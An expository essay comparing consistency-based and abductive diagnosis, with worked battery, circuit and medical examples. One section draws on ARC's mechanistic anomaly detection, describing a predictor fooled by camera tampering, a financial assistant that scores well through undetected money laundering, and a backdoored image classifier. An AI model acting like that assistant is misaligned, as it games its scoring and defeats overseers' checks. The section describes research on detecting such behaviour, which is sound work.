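# Abductive and consistency-based diagnosis, and what it means for a behavior to be explained

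## What is the difference between being explained and not being contradicted?

Automated diagnosis is a branch of artificial intelligence whose programs work out the state of a device from a description of it and some measurements. Many of the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s did this for medicine or engineering. Lucas (1998), in *Analysis of notions of diagnosis*, recalls that researchers noticed how poorly they understood the principles of diagnosis only after reliable programs proved much harder to build than expected. Around the mid-1980s they began to state those principles formally, mostly in logic, and two definitions came to dominate. Consistency-based diagnosis looks for assumptions about the device that the measurements do not contradict, while abductive diagnosis looks for assumptions that imply the measurements. Luca Console and Pietro Torasso showed in 1991 that these are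 the two ends of a range of possible definitions.

An assumption can be consistent with an observation without explaining it. *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis* (Poole, 1989) uses the example of a battery that has a voltage between 1.2 and 1.6 volts when it works normally. Suppose a voltmeter shows 1.4 volts. That reading is consistent with the battery being normal, but normality doesn't imply it, since a normal battery could also have produced a reading of 1.3 or 1.5. A reading of 0.8 would contradict the assumption that the battery is normal, so anyone who trusts the meter would have to give up that assumption.

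The difference is hard to notice in everyday speech. Most people would accept "because the battery is fine" as an answer to why the meter reads 1.4. A diagnostic program needs a stricter rule, and stating that rule requires some defined terms.

The system description is the set of statements a program contains about how a device works. For the battery, it consists of one sentence about the normal voltage and any statements about faulty batteries. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) set out the theory now called consistency-based diagnosis and wrote the system description as a set of sentences in first-order logic. He intended the theory to apply well beyond circuits. One of his examples is that an adult's heart normally beats between 70 and 90 times a minute, which has the same form as the sentence about the battery.

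A device consists of components, each in one of several modes. *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (de Kleer and Williams, 1989) gives the example of a valve, which may be open, closed, clogged or leaky, but only one at a time. Poole's example is a battery, which can be normal, flat (above 0.3 volts and up to 1.2) or shorted (exactly zero volts).

Most devices also take inputs. For example, an inverter is a digital part that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so predicting its output requires knowing its input. These inputs are the context, which the program takes as given and a diagnosis doesn't have to explain. The observations are the measured values that a diagnosis must agree with or account for. It can be hard to tell which values are context and which are observations. Poole imagines a device with a port at each end, where someone feeds a 4 into the left port and reads a 16 at the right. This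 person may have observed a 4 and a 16, or only that a 16 came out when a 4 went in. Poole asked people informally which it was and got no clear result, except that everyone he asked denied that the other answer was sensible.

### Two relations between sets of values

Theseider Dupré, in *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited* (2000), defines both relations by sets of values, so that it makes no difference whether the system description consists of logical sentences or of equations. Assume a mode for every component, call that assignment F, and fix the context. For any quantity *p* that someone can measure, let S be the smallest set of values such that the system description, the modes and the context together imply that *p* takes one of the values in S. In logical notation, with SD for the system description, CXT for the context and a finite S = {v₁, …, vₙ}, this means that

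SD ∪ F ∪ CXT ⊨ p(v₁) ∨ … ∨ p(vₙ)

and that no smaller part of S would do. (The sign ⊨ stands for "implies" and ∨ for "or".) The requirement that S be the smallest such set matters, because a program that can show the voltage to lie between 1.2 and 1.6 can also show it to lie between 0 and 100. For the battery S is a stretch of voltages instead of a finite list, but the idea carries over. Now let O be the set of values that the observation leaves open. An exact reading leaves open just one. Then:

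- the account is **consistent** with the observation if S and O overlap (S ∩ O ≠ ∅);
- the account **covers** the observation if S lies inside O (S ⊆ O).

Theseider Dupré uses the word "implies" for the second relation. With an exact reading *v*, consistency requires only that S contain *v*, while covering requires that S contain *v* and nothing else.

The table applies this to Poole's three modes and to a fourth, "unknown", which the system description does not mention. "Consistent" marks the cases where the account neither contradicts nor explains the reading.

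| Mode of the battery | S, in volts | Reading of 1.4 | Reading of 0.8 | Reading of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | between 1.2 and 1.6 | consistent | conflict | conflict |
| flat | above 0.3, up to 1.2 | conflict | consistent | conflict |
| shorted | 0 only | conflict | conflict | covers |
| unknown | any voltage | consistent | consistent | consistent |

Only "shorted" covers a reading, because it is the only mode that fixes the voltage. There are two ways to make "normal" cover the observation too. Poole's is to make the assumption more specific. For a reading of 1.403 volts, his abductive program assumes that the battery is working normally and producing 1.403 volts. This implies the reading, though arguably only by repeating it. The other way is to make the observation coarser. If we replace the voltmeter with a tester whose green lamp lights up for anything from 1 to 1.8 volts, then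 O is that whole range when the lamp is on. The normal battery's S lies inside it, so "the battery is normal" covers the observation. Since neither the battery nor our knowledge of batteries has changed, we have to settle how finely to describe what happened before we can ask whether an account covers it.

An account that covers an observation is also consistent with it, provided S is not empty, because every value in S is then also in O. When an account has no bearing on a quantity, Theseider Dupré keeps S from being empty by treating the account as predicting every value the quantity could take. Contradictory assumptions could still empty S, for instance if a program assumed the battery to be both normal and shorted. Such an account would cover any reading, because the empty set lies inside every set. The textbook section *Abduction*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational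 Agents*, makes the same point in logical terms, saying that an explanation has to be free of contradictions because a contradiction implies everything. An account can also be consistent with an observation without covering it, as the normal battery at 1.4 volts shows.

De Kleer and Williams introduced the unknown mode and gave one to every component. It makes no predictions, so it can never conflict with the evidence. They added it so that a program could still report which component was misbehaving when it met an unforeseen fault. Earlier programs took useless measurements or gave up in such cases. But "the battery is in some unknown state" is consistent with every possible reading and explains none of them, because it leaves every voltage open.

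An account can have this weakness without being empty. Theseider Dupré describes a tank filled by a pump, with a control system that regulates the outflow. When the pump weakens, the inflow decreases, the level starts to drop below its expected value, and the control system reduces the outflow. His system description records only whether each quantity is above, at or below its expected value. Since inflow and outflow are now both below theirs, the difference between them could be above, at or below its own, so the pump fault is consistent with whatever the level does next but covers none of it. He asks whether anyone would consider that a good explanation.

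De Kleer and Williams require diagnoses only to be consistent, but their program, Sherlock, favors candidates that cover a measurement, meaning they predict it, over candidates that are only consistent with it. After every measurement, Sherlock revises the probability of each candidate set of modes, using how likely the measured value would be if the candidate were true. This likelihood is 1 if the candidate predicts the value and 0 if the candidate rules it out. If the candidate does neither, Sherlock divides 1 by the number of possible values, which gives one half for a digital signal. De Kleer and Williams admit that this last figure assumes all the values are equally likely, which is sometimes false.

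In Reiter's theory, if the observations are consistent with every component working normally, the only diagnosis is that nothing is faulty. Reiter thinks this is right, since nobody has observed anything wrong. That is hard to dispute for a battery that reads 1.4 volts, but it is less convincing when someone has deliberately made things look normal.

### The diamond in the vault

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes such a situation. ARC works on the theory of keeping AI systems in line with what people intend, and ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a neural network to output information it has computed internally. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. In the paper's example, several cameras point at a diamond in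 a vault, and a network predicts what they will show over the next hour. In the training examples, whenever the diamond appears to stay in the vault, it really does stay there. The network then receives a new input and again predicts that the cameras will show a diamond. The predicted pictures look the same whether the diamond will still be there or a robber will have replaced it with a fake or tampered with the cameras.

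ARC proposes to examine the reason for the prediction. Suppose researchers have a mechanistic explanation, in terms of the network's weights and usual inputs, of why it usually predicts a diamond. In ARC's illustration, the explanation is roughly that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms, and the image stays the same because the arrangement does. The researchers then ask whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction on a new input. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, it does not. The image now stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in nearly the same way. ARC argues that even a replica correct to the last atom would break the explanation. The atoms usually stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but in the robbery an enormous disturbance happened to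 restore the same arrangement.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) defines a mechanistic anomaly as an input on which a network does well by the training measure, but for a "different reason" than the one that makes it do well in training. The paper's example is a financial assistant that scores well in training because it makes good financial decisions, but scores well on a new input because it carries out a money-laundering scheme that the scoring doesn't detect. ARC points out that a network may handle an innocuous input in an abnormal way, or an unusual input in the normal way, so searching for unusual inputs is not the same as searching for mechanistic anomalies.

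The problem remains open. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, observe that anyone with the correct answers can check whether a network's output is right, but that there is no principled way to determine whether normal or anomalous internal mechanisms produced it. Their example is a network that labels an image "airplane" either because it responded to the features of an airplane or because it responded to a checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained it to recognize. *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano's announcement of his return to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as executive director, still puts mechanistic explanations at the core of the center's plan. According to a note in the post, ARC has not spent much time lately on how to use the causes of a regularity once it has them, because finding explanations will probably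 be harder.

None of these works uses the vocabulary of diagnosis or makes the comparison with the battery, but the comparison is fairly natural. The new input corresponds to the context, the prediction of a diamond to the observation, and the usual explanation to "the battery is normal". Running the network shows what it predicts, much as the voltmeter shows the voltage, but leaves open what the explanation alone would have led anyone to expect. ARC's test is whether the explanation "still applies", which could mean that the explanation covers the prediction or merely that the two are consistent.

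The choice between consistency and covering matters most when the explanation implies nothing about what is observed. Suppose the robber tampers with the cameras. If the explanation implies that cameras cut off from the vault will show something other than the diamond, then a diamond on screen contradicts it, and a detector built on either relation raises the alarm. But if researchers drew the explanation from examples without tampering, it may imply nothing about such cameras. Its S then contains every picture, including the diamond, just as the unknown mode's S contains every voltage. A detector that requires only consistency accepts the input, while one that requires covering flags it.

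Requiring an explanation to cover the observation also raises a problem, because an explanation of a large network may well be loose, like the battery's normal range. It might imply that a diamond will appear on camera without implying the exact image. That is enough to cover the observation "a diamond appears", as it was for the tester with the green lamp. But if the observation is the exact pattern of millions of pixels, the explanation doesn't cover it, even when nobody has touched the diamond.

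## How do the two methods diagnose the same fault?

Poole compared the two methods on a pair of batteries connected in series, so that their voltages add up. Suppose a voltmeter across such a pair shows 1.45 volts. A normal battery has between 1.2 and 1.6 volts, so two normal ones would give more than 2.4, and at least one of these two must have something wrong with it. (Poole's own readings were slightly different. This one keeps the arithmetic simple.)

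### Withdrawing assumptions

Consistency-based diagnosis begins by assuming that everything works. Call the batteries b1 and b2. If both are normal, the total lies between 2.4 and 3.2 volts, which contradicts the reading, so the program has to withdraw an assumption. Withdrawing the assumption that b1 is normal removes the contradiction. With b2 still between 1.2 and 1.6 volts, b1 must be between −0.15 and 0.25 volts, and nothing in the system description forbids a negative voltage. Withdrawing the assumption about b2 instead also removes the contradiction. The method therefore returns two diagnoses, "b1 is abnormal" and "b2 is abnormal".

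Both batteries could be abnormal, of course. Reiter leaves that answer out on a principle of parsimony, because without one "every component is broken" would count as a diagnosis of nearly any faulty device. He writes AB(c) for "component c is abnormal". A diagnosis is then a minimal set Δ of components for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c is a component outside Δ}

is consistent, where OBS stands for the observations (Reiter includes the inputs among them) and ¬ for "not". "Minimal" means that no smaller part of Δ would do. It does not mean that Δ has the fewest members of any diagnosis.

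A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be normal, given the observations. Johan de Kleer introduced the idea in 1976 in work on troubleshooting electronic circuits, and Michael Genesereth was among the first to describe devices in logic for troubleshooting. Reiter built his theory on both. The battery pair has only one conflict, {b1, b2}, so it doesn't show how conflicts combine. A circuit in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) does. Three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, each receive 2 and 3 and should produce 6. Adder A1 adds the results of M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds those of M2 and M3. Both should produce 12, but A1 produces 10.

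If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, A1 would produce 12 instead of 10, so {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict. A2's output is correct, but it reveals a second conflict. If M1 and A1 work, M1 produces 6, so M2 must have produced 4 for A1 to produce 10. If M3 and A2 also work, A2 should then produce 10. It produces 12, so {M1, A1, M3, A2} is also a conflict.

A diagnosis must include at least one member of every conflict, because the components in a conflict cannot all be working. M1 and A1 each belong to both conflicts, so each is a diagnosis by itself. M2 belongs to only one and must be combined with a member of the other, which gives {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are always exactly the minimal sets that contain a member of every conflict. De Kleer and Williams arrived at the same result independently, though without formal definitions. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022)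 still defines conflicts this way and computes diagnoses from them.

These diagnoses do make predictions, but only from the components still assumed to be normal. If only M1 is abnormal, M2 must have produced 6. If M2 and M3 are abnormal, M2 must have produced 4. Reiter then supposes that someone measures M2's output and finds 5. This rules out all four diagnoses, and four larger ones replace them, each consisting of M2, either M1 or A1, and either M3 or A2.

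De Kleer and Williams assume that the outputs of a faulty component carry no information, and they allow it to behave correctly on some inputs. Their program therefore needs no description of faults, but its diagnoses explain little. An abnormal b1 could have any voltage, like a battery in the unknown mode, so "b1 is abnormal" is consistent with the reading but does not cover it. Instead, the reading and the assumption that b2 is normal together imply that b1 is abnormal. Poole describes the general contrast in the same way. In consistency-based diagnosis the observations imply that one of the diagnoses holds, while in abductive diagnosis each diagnosis implies the observations.

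Lucas (1997), in *Symbolic diagnosis and its formalisation*, shows that consistency-based diagnosis can give strange results. Suppose the description of an electrical device includes its plug. Simulating the removal of the plug takes away the predictions that the observations contradicted, so the method returns the plug as a diagnosis. That is absurd if the device was running badly at the time, rather than not running at all. Lucas notes that Kurt Konolige calls such diagnoses "excuses". Adding a rule that a device with a faulty plug does nothing would exclude this diagnosis, but that rule already describes how a component behaves when it fails.

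### Implying the reading

Abductive diagnosis depends on statements of that sort. Poole defines it in terms of Theorist, a system for reasoning with hypotheses that he developed with colleagues. The user supplies a set F of facts and a set H of possible hypotheses. A set D of hypotheses drawn from H explains an observation g if

F ∪ D ⊨ g, and F ∪ D is consistent.

An abductive diagnosis is a minimal D of this kind. Poole expresses consistency-based diagnosis in the same framework by adding the observations to F and limiting H to assumptions of normality. The program then keeps as many of those assumptions as it can. In abductive diagnosis, the observations stay outside F because the program has to derive them.

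For the batteries, H contains the hypotheses that a battery is normal, flat (above 0.3 and up to 1.2 volts) or shorted (zero volts). F contains the voltage each of these modes produces and the rule that the total is the sum of the batteries' voltages.

| Modes of the two batteries | Total, in volts | Is 1.45 possible? |
|---|---|---|
| both normal | between 2.4 and 3.2 | no |
| one normal, one flat | between 1.5 and 2.8 | no |
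| one normal, one shorted | between 1.2 and 1.6 | yes |
| both flat | above 0.6, up to 2.4 | yes |
| one flat, one shorted | above 0.3, up to 1.2 | no |
| both shorted | 0 | no |

This gives three kinds of answer: b1 is shorted and b2 is normal, b1 is normal and b2 is shorted, or both are flat. In the first two cases, the normal battery supplies all 1.45 volts. In the third, b1 supplies between 0.3 and 1.15 volts and b2 supplies the rest. As with the single battery, Poole's hypotheses about normal and flat batteries have to include a voltage, or they wouldn't imply the exact reading.

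Poole's own reading for this example was 1.517 volts, which adds one more entry to the list. A barely flat battery at 0.31 volts and a barely normal one at 1.207 volts add up to exactly 1.517. His paper leaves this combination out. It can't occur at 1.45 volts, because a flat battery and a normal one always give more than 1.5 volts together.

These answers are more informative than "b1 is abnormal", and one of them, two flat batteries, is new. The consistency-based program never proposed two faulty batteries because one was enough to remove the contradiction. To give it the same knowledge of faults, Poole adds a statement that every battery is normal, flat or shorted. The program can then infer that if b1 is normal, b2's voltage must be between −0.15 and 0.25 volts, which is too low for a normal or flat battery, so b2 is shorted. But it still never returns two flat batteries as long as it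 assumes only normality and withdraws as few of those assumptions as possible. Poole therefore has it also assume the absence of each particular fault. Two flat batteries is then the only answer consistent with both "b1 is not shorted" and "b2 is not shorted", so the program returns it along with the other two.

Knowledge of faults also undermines the use of minimal sets. In Reiter's theory a minimal diagnosis can stand for all the larger ones that contain it, because if b1 alone may be broken, then b1 and b2 may both be. *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter 1990) shows that this can fail, using two inverters in series. The input is 0 and the output is 1, although two working inverters would output 0. Without knowledge of how inverters fail, either or both could be faulty. But if a faulty inverter can only pass its input through unchanged or always produce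 0, they can't both be faulty. A faulty second inverter that outputs 1 must have received 1 from the first, which is the correct output for the first inverter's input of 0. De Kleer and colleagues therefore define a diagnosis as a complete assignment of "normal" or "abnormal" to every component, and treat minimal diagnoses as a special case. According to Lucas, researchers came to see minimality as a measure of a diagnosis's plausibility rather than as part of its definition.

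### Diseases and symptoms

Before Poole, James Reggia, Dana Nau and Pearl Wang had also looked for causes that account for the evidence. They developed a method called set covering and applied it to medicine. It requires a list of disorders, a list of symptoms and a record of which disorders can cause which symptoms. A diagnosis is a set of disorders that includes a possible cause for every observed symptom. In an example from Lucas, influenza can cause coughing, fever and sneezing, a cold can cause coughing and sneezing, and pneumonia can cause fever and shortness of breath. A patient with a cough and a fever may have influenza, or a cold and pneumonia together. Influenza and a cold together would also account for both symptoms, but the cold would be redundant.

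Reggia and his colleagues at first accepted only the diagnoses with the fewest disorders, which here would leave only influenza. Reiter objected that this rule was too strict, because in one of his circuits it would keep a single faulty gate and exclude two pairs of gates that he found just as reasonable to suspect. He reports that Reggia's group had independently come to the same view.

Saying that influenza *can* cause a cough is weaker than saying that it implies one. Luca Console and Pietro Torasso, whose theory Lucas also describes, represent the weaker claim by adding an assumption to each uncertain link. In Lucas's example, influenza always causes fever and fever always causes thirst, but influenza causes muscle pain only if an unnamed condition holds. For a patient with thirst and muscle pain, one diagnosis is influenza plus the unnamed condition, and another is influenza plus sport,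 which always causes muscle pain. Either diagnosis implies both symptoms. The unnamed condition may not explain much, however, since its only role is to make the implication hold.

Console and Torasso also rule out any diagnosis that implies a symptom the patient is known not to have. Suppose the patient in the example has no chills. Fever can cause chills, but again only under a further condition, so influenza remains possible as long as the program doesn't assume that condition too.

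New evidence can therefore remove a suspected cause either by contradicting it or by making it unnecessary. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives an example of the second. An alarm goes off when there is a fire or when someone tampers with it, so either would explain the noise. If there is also smoke, which only a fire produces in this example, the only minimal explanation is a fire. The evidence doesn't rule out tampering, but the fire already explains the noise, so the program no longer needs to assume tampering.

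### An undersized battery

Poole then asks what happens when someone discovers a new kind of fault. Suppose small batteries, which supply 0.5 to 0.8 volts, sometimes get into the circuit by mistake. This adds three answers for the reading of 1.45 volts, bringing the total to six. Both batteries may be small, with at least 0.65 volts each, or one may be small and the other flat, with the flat one supplying between 0.65 and 0.95 volts. The second case counts twice because either battery can be the small one. A small battery can't be paired with a normal one, because the total would exceed 1.7 volts, or with a shorted one, because the total would be at most 0.8 volts.

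The abductive program needs one new hypothesis, that a battery is small, and one new fact about the voltage of small batteries, but no changes to its existing contents.

Poole finds that two statements in the consistency-based program have become false. One is that every battery is normal, flat or shorted. The other is his rule that any battery above 0.3 volts and up to 1.2 is flat. He has to divide that range in three, so that a battery in the middle part, between 0.5 and 0.8 volts, may be flat or small.

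Part of this work is needed because Poole's rules go from the voltage to the fault. If the description instead gave the range of voltages for each mode, the statement about flat batteries would still be true after the discovery, and only the list of modes would need to change. The list is harder to do without, because the program can conclude that an abnormal battery is shorted only if the description lists all the other possible faults. An abductive program doesn't have to state that its list of faults is complete. Someone who treats its answers as the only possibilities is adding that assumption themselves.

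### Two meanings of "normal"

Poole points out that researchers use "normal" in two ways. A component may be normal in general, meaning it always works correctly, or normal in this case, meaning it gave the correct result this time. A clock that stopped at noon is normal in this case if someone looks at it at noon.

Poole again uses a pair of inverters, this time with an input of 1 and an output of 1. Two working inverters would produce this output, so the consistency-based method returns the empty diagnosis, which names no faulty component. How to interpret this diagnosis depends on the meaning of "normal".

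If it means normal in general, we learn almost nothing from the empty diagnosis. Either inverter, or both, may be broken in a way that doesn't show on this input, though the observation gives no reason to suspect them. Poole finds this reading in de Kleer's work and sees an advantage in it, which is that the true state of the circuit is always among the possibilities left open.

If "normal" means that a component worked correctly in this case, we can infer more from the observation. Suppose the first inverter gave the wrong result. It received a 1, so it passed on a 1, which the second inverter should have turned into 0. The final output was 1, so the second inverter was wrong as well. Either both inverters were right or both were wrong. De Kleer and colleagues discuss an earlier framework that uses this meaning, in which each inverter serves as an alibi for the other. The empty diagnosis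 now asserts that both were right, but parsimony is the only reason to prefer it to the diagnosis that both were wrong. If both were wrong, the empty diagnosis is false, and we couldn't tell from the observation.

When two inverters are faulty but the output is correct, the second fault has cancelled the effect of the first. The same thing happened in the vault robbery, where the missing diamond would have changed the picture if the thief hadn't left a fake in its place.

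Abductive diagnosis can use only the narrower meaning of "abnormal". Suppose an inverter receives a 1 and returns a 1. The hypothesis that it is abnormal in general doesn't imply this output, since a faulty inverter may still return the correct output for some inputs. The hypothesis that it gave the wrong result this time does, because a digital signal has only two values and the correct one was 0. For batteries, the narrower meaning isn't enough by itself, since a battery can produce many different wrong voltages.

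The battery pair can produce an empty diagnosis too. Suppose it reads 2.44 volts, which is just possible for two normal batteries. The consistency-based program finds nothing wrong. The abductive program also finds that both may be normal, but it adds that one may be normal and the other flat, for example at 1.5 and 0.94 volts. If it knows about overcharged batteries, with 1.6 to 2 volts, it adds a flat one paired with an overcharged one. (Poole uses this reading as well, and lists only the first and last of these answers.)

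Poole considers this comparison unfair, though it may make the abductive program seem more thorough. If "normal" means normal in general, the empty diagnosis allows for all these faults without listing them. If it means normal in this case, parsimony has removed them, and an abductive program that preferred explanations with fewer faults would remove them too.

### What each method has to know

Poole concludes that there is no single correct logical definition of diagnosis. In his view, the two methods are equally powerful but require different knowledge, so a description written for one will not work for the other. His main evidence is a series of worked cases like these. He had earlier shown that the methods give the same diagnoses for simple lists of faults and symptoms, provided each gets the knowledge it needs. Reiter also reproduced set covering within his own theory. He reversed its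 statements, so that an observed cough implies that the patient has at least one of the disorders that cause coughing, and assumed each disorder was absent unless the evidence required it. This gave the same minimal diagnoses. However, the two methods agree only when the description of the device meets certain conditions.

The two kinds of knowledge differ, for example, in the rule for batteries in series. The consistency-based program has to reason from the total voltage back to the separate batteries, so Poole gives it the rule that if the pair has a certain voltage, the two batteries have voltages that add up to it. The abductive program has to derive the total, so its rule is that if the batteries have two particular voltages, the pair has their sum. Theseider Dupré later restated Poole's point that the choice of definition determines the form the same knowledge should take.

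Poole says that writing every rule in both directions brings no advantage and that the two forms don't mix well. For addition it would do no harm, since both rules are true. But "a flat battery has between 0.3 and 1.2 volts" describes only flat batteries, while "a battery with between 0.3 and 1.2 volts is flat" implies that no other fault gives a voltage in that range, which the small batteries disproved.

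Which kind of knowledge is easier to get depends on the subject. Lucas points out that nobody has experience of how a newly made device fails, so anyone diagnosing it has to rely on how it should work. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives an opposite case, a tutoring program that tries to work out what a student understands from the student's answers. The student has no normal behavior to depart from, but the program can still look for combinations of understanding and misunderstanding that would produce the answers.

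The choice of method has less effect on the amount of computation. A consistency-based program works forward from the observations until it reaches a contradiction, whereas an abductive program works backward from the observations to hypotheses that would imply them. Poole argues that the two search essentially the same possibilities if the descriptions follow his recommendations.

### When a fault is missing from the list

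Suppose both batteries are small and the pair reads 1.45 volts, but neither program's model includes small batteries. The abductive program answers that one battery is shorted and the other normal, or that both are flat. The consistency-based program with a list of faults gives the same answers. All of them are wrong, but neither program can detect the error, because known faults could have produced the reading. The consistency-based program that models only normal batteries does slightly better. It correctly reports that b1 or b2 is abnormal, but doesn't identify the fault.

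The methods differ more clearly when no known fault fits. For example, a single battery might read 0.2 volts, which is too high for a shorted battery and too low for a flat one. The abductive program finds no diagnosis because none of its hypotheses implies the reading. This doesn't help someone who wants the battery fixed, but it does show that the program lacks some knowledge. Poole mentions letting the program assume any observation it can't explain, but calls such techniques unsatisfying.

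A consistency-based program that has a model of only normal batteries correctly reports that this one is abnormal. Adding Poole's rules about faults makes the result worse. Since the battery isn't normal, the list of modes leaves only flat and shorted, and the program returns both as possible diagnoses. The measured 0.2 volts fits neither, but the program can't detect this because rules that go from voltages to faults don't specify what voltage a flat battery has. Adding the voltage of each mode would reveal the error, because the observation would then contradict the description itself. In Reiter's theory, there is no diagnosis in that case.

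An observation may concern something the description doesn't cover, such as a warm battery when none of the program's statements mention temperature. An abductive program that has to explain the warmth again finds no diagnosis. A consistency-based program produces the same diagnoses as before, since the warmth contradicts nothing. Poole counts this as a weakness of the consistency-based method, because the program cannot detect when its knowledge is too limited to explain an observation.

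De Kleer and colleagues argue against leaving the list of faults open so that a component may also fail in some way nobody has described. Nothing useful would then follow from calling the component abnormal, they object, which defeats the purpose of describing its faults. They note that probabilities offer one way around this, as in the later program by de Kleer and Williams that gave every component an unknown mode. Collins (1994), in *Process-Based Diagnosis*, writes that earlier programs had tended either to depend on explicit descriptions of faults or to produce unintuitive results. He aimed to explain failures as well as a program with such descriptions could, while still handling failures nobody had foreseen.

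## Which observations have to be explained?

If a system description contains nothing about temperature, an abductive program finds no diagnosis for a warm battery, and a consistency-based program ignores the warmth. Each method applies the same requirement to every observation, regardless of how much the description contains about it. *A spectrum of logical definitions of model-based diagnosis* (Console and Torasso, 1991) combines the two methods in a definition that allows a separate decision for each observation about whether a diagnosis must explain it or only be consistent with it.

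Let OBS be the set of all observations, and let OBS⁺ be the part of it that a diagnosis has to cover. In Theseider Dupré's restatement, an assignment of modes F is a diagnosis if

1. F is consistent with all the observations in OBS, and
2. F covers every observation in OBS⁺.

If OBS⁺ is empty, the second condition requires nothing, and the definition reduces to consistency-based diagnosis. If OBS⁺ contains every observation, it reduces to abductive diagnosis. OBS⁺ can also contain only some of the observations. Consistency has to hold for all the observations taken together. For example, a fault that forces two quantities to be equal may be consistent with the first being low and with the second being high, but not with both at once.

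An invented example shows how the diagnoses depend on the choice of OBS⁺. Suppose a component can have any of three faults, A, B and C, but only one at a time. Technicians can measure two quantities, *p* and *q*, each of which may be low, normal or high. Both are normal in a working component, but the technicians find that *p* is low and *q* is high. According to the system description, A makes *p* low, while B makes *q* high and leaves *p* either low or normal. The description doesn't include A's effect on *q* or any effects of C. The last four columns of the table show whether each fault counts as a diagnosis when the technicians require it to cover neither quantity, only *p*, only *q*, or both.

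| Fault | Values allowed for *p* | Values allowed for *q* | Cover neither | Cover *p* | Cover *q* | Cover both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | any | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | low or normal | high | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | any | any | yes | no | no | no |

All four columns have the same measurements and system description, but the answer is A, B and C in one, A in another, B in a third, and nothing in the last.

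C is listed in the first of these columns only because nobody has written down what it does. A silent fault like this allows every value, so it passes the consistency test whatever the readings are. The technicians could not rule out C however many times they measured *p* and *q*.

Requiring a diagnosis to explain both observations has the opposite problem, because it leaves no diagnosis at all. There is clearly a fault, and A and B each explain one observation, but no fault on the list implies both. The lack of a diagnosis doesn't mean that the component is fine, or even that the evidence contradicts A, B or C. If A and B were faults of two different components, the device could have both, and together they would imply a low *p* and a high *q*.

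Adding an observation to OBS⁺ can only remove diagnoses, though it removes none if all the remaining candidates already cover that observation. The first condition stays the same and the second becomes stricter, so any fault that passes the new test must have passed the old one. With *n* observations there are 2ⁿ ways to choose OBS⁺, and many of them can't be ranked by strictness. For example, requiring *p* to be covered and requiring *q* to be covered are both stricter than requiring neither, but one leaves A and the other leaves B, so neither is stricter than the other.

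A program that reports only minimal diagnoses may still seem to find new ones when OBS⁺ grows. The lecture slides *Model-based Reasoning* use the example of a patient with thirst and muscle pain. Influenza always causes thirst (through fever) but causes muscle pain only under an unnamed condition. If only the thirst has to be covered, influenza alone is enough, because it is consistent with the muscle pain. If both symptoms have to be covered, the minimal diagnoses become influenza with the unnamed condition and influenza with sport. Both of these also met the weaker requirement, but they were not reported because they were not minimal when influenza alone was enough.

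### When is it safe to require an explanation?

Console and Torasso relate the strictness of a definition of diagnosis to the completeness of the system description. As Theseider Dupré reports their guidance, a diagnosis should have to cover an observation if the description contains all the possible explanations for it, and otherwise should only have to be consistent with it.

If B is the only thing that can raise *q*, then the high *q* means B must be present, and it is right to exclude A and C. But suppose C also raises *q* and nobody has recorded this. If C is the actual fault, requiring diagnoses to cover *q* removes the correct answer and leaves B. The technicians would have no sign of the mistake, since B fits both measurements and even implies one of them. Requiring only consistency would keep C on the list, but it would keep every other candidate too.

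Putting an observation in OBS⁺ therefore assumes that nothing outside the description caused it. This fits badly with de Kleer and Williams's unknown mode. That mode makes no predictions, so if an observation has to be covered, a diagnosis cannot use the mode to attribute it to an unforeseen fault.

A description can list every fault and still not satisfy the guidance. In the example, A, B and C might well be the only ways the component can fail, but the description would still lack the effects of C. It might also include the right fault but specify it too vaguely, as in "flat" without a voltage. Theseider Dupré connects the guidance with Poole's advice to anticipate explanations, which means the writer of the description has to think ahead about what it will need to explain. He calls the property backward completeness. It differs from being fully predictive, which concerns what follows from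 each assignment of modes.

Lucas writes that the knowledge bases of real diagnostic systems are almost always incomplete, so we can rarely be sure of having all the explanations. Taken literally, the guidance would therefore usually leave OBS⁺ empty. I think it is more useful as a way to compare observations than as a test they must pass.

Engineers may know nearly everything that can stop a pump but very little about what makes it noisy. They could then require a diagnosis to explain why the pump stopped, and only to be consistent with the noise.

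### Explaining only what is abnormal

A simpler policy is to cover all the abnormal observations and require consistency with the normal ones. Lucas mentions it as a way to combine knowledge of normal behavior with knowledge of faults.

The appeal is easy to see in medicine, where a description may consist mostly of rules about which diseases cause which symptoms. If a patient has a fever and OBS⁺ is empty, "no disease" counts as a diagnosis, because a rule that influenza causes fever is consistent with a healthy person having one. A program that worked this way would find no disease in any patient. Requiring a diagnosis to cover the fever solves this. But the diagnosis shouldn't also have to cover the patient's normal pulse, because a list of diseases and their symptoms has no rule that implies a normal pulse.

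Console and Torasso's abductive theory already contains a similar division, since a diagnosis must imply the symptoms that are present but only avoid implying those that are absent. If we count the absence of a symptom as an observation, this theory lies between the consistency-based and abductive ends of the range.

The policy also works well in the example with three faults if we change one measurement, so that *p* is normal and *q* is high. A is now impossible, since it makes *p* low. Only *q* is abnormal, so a diagnosis has to cover *q*, and the answer is B. If B also had to cover the normal value of *p*, there would be no diagnosis, because B allows *p* to be low, which is a poor reason to reject it.

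The policy fails on the original measurements. Both values are abnormal, so both have to be covered, and no fault remains as a diagnosis. The guidance about completeness would have been more useful here, because it would have led the technicians to ask whether the description is equally complete for *p* and *q*. If they trust it only for *q*, they should cover only *q*, which gives B. Covering what is abnormal is a good substitute for that guidance when a description deals mainly with the causes of abnormal findings, as medical descriptions often do.

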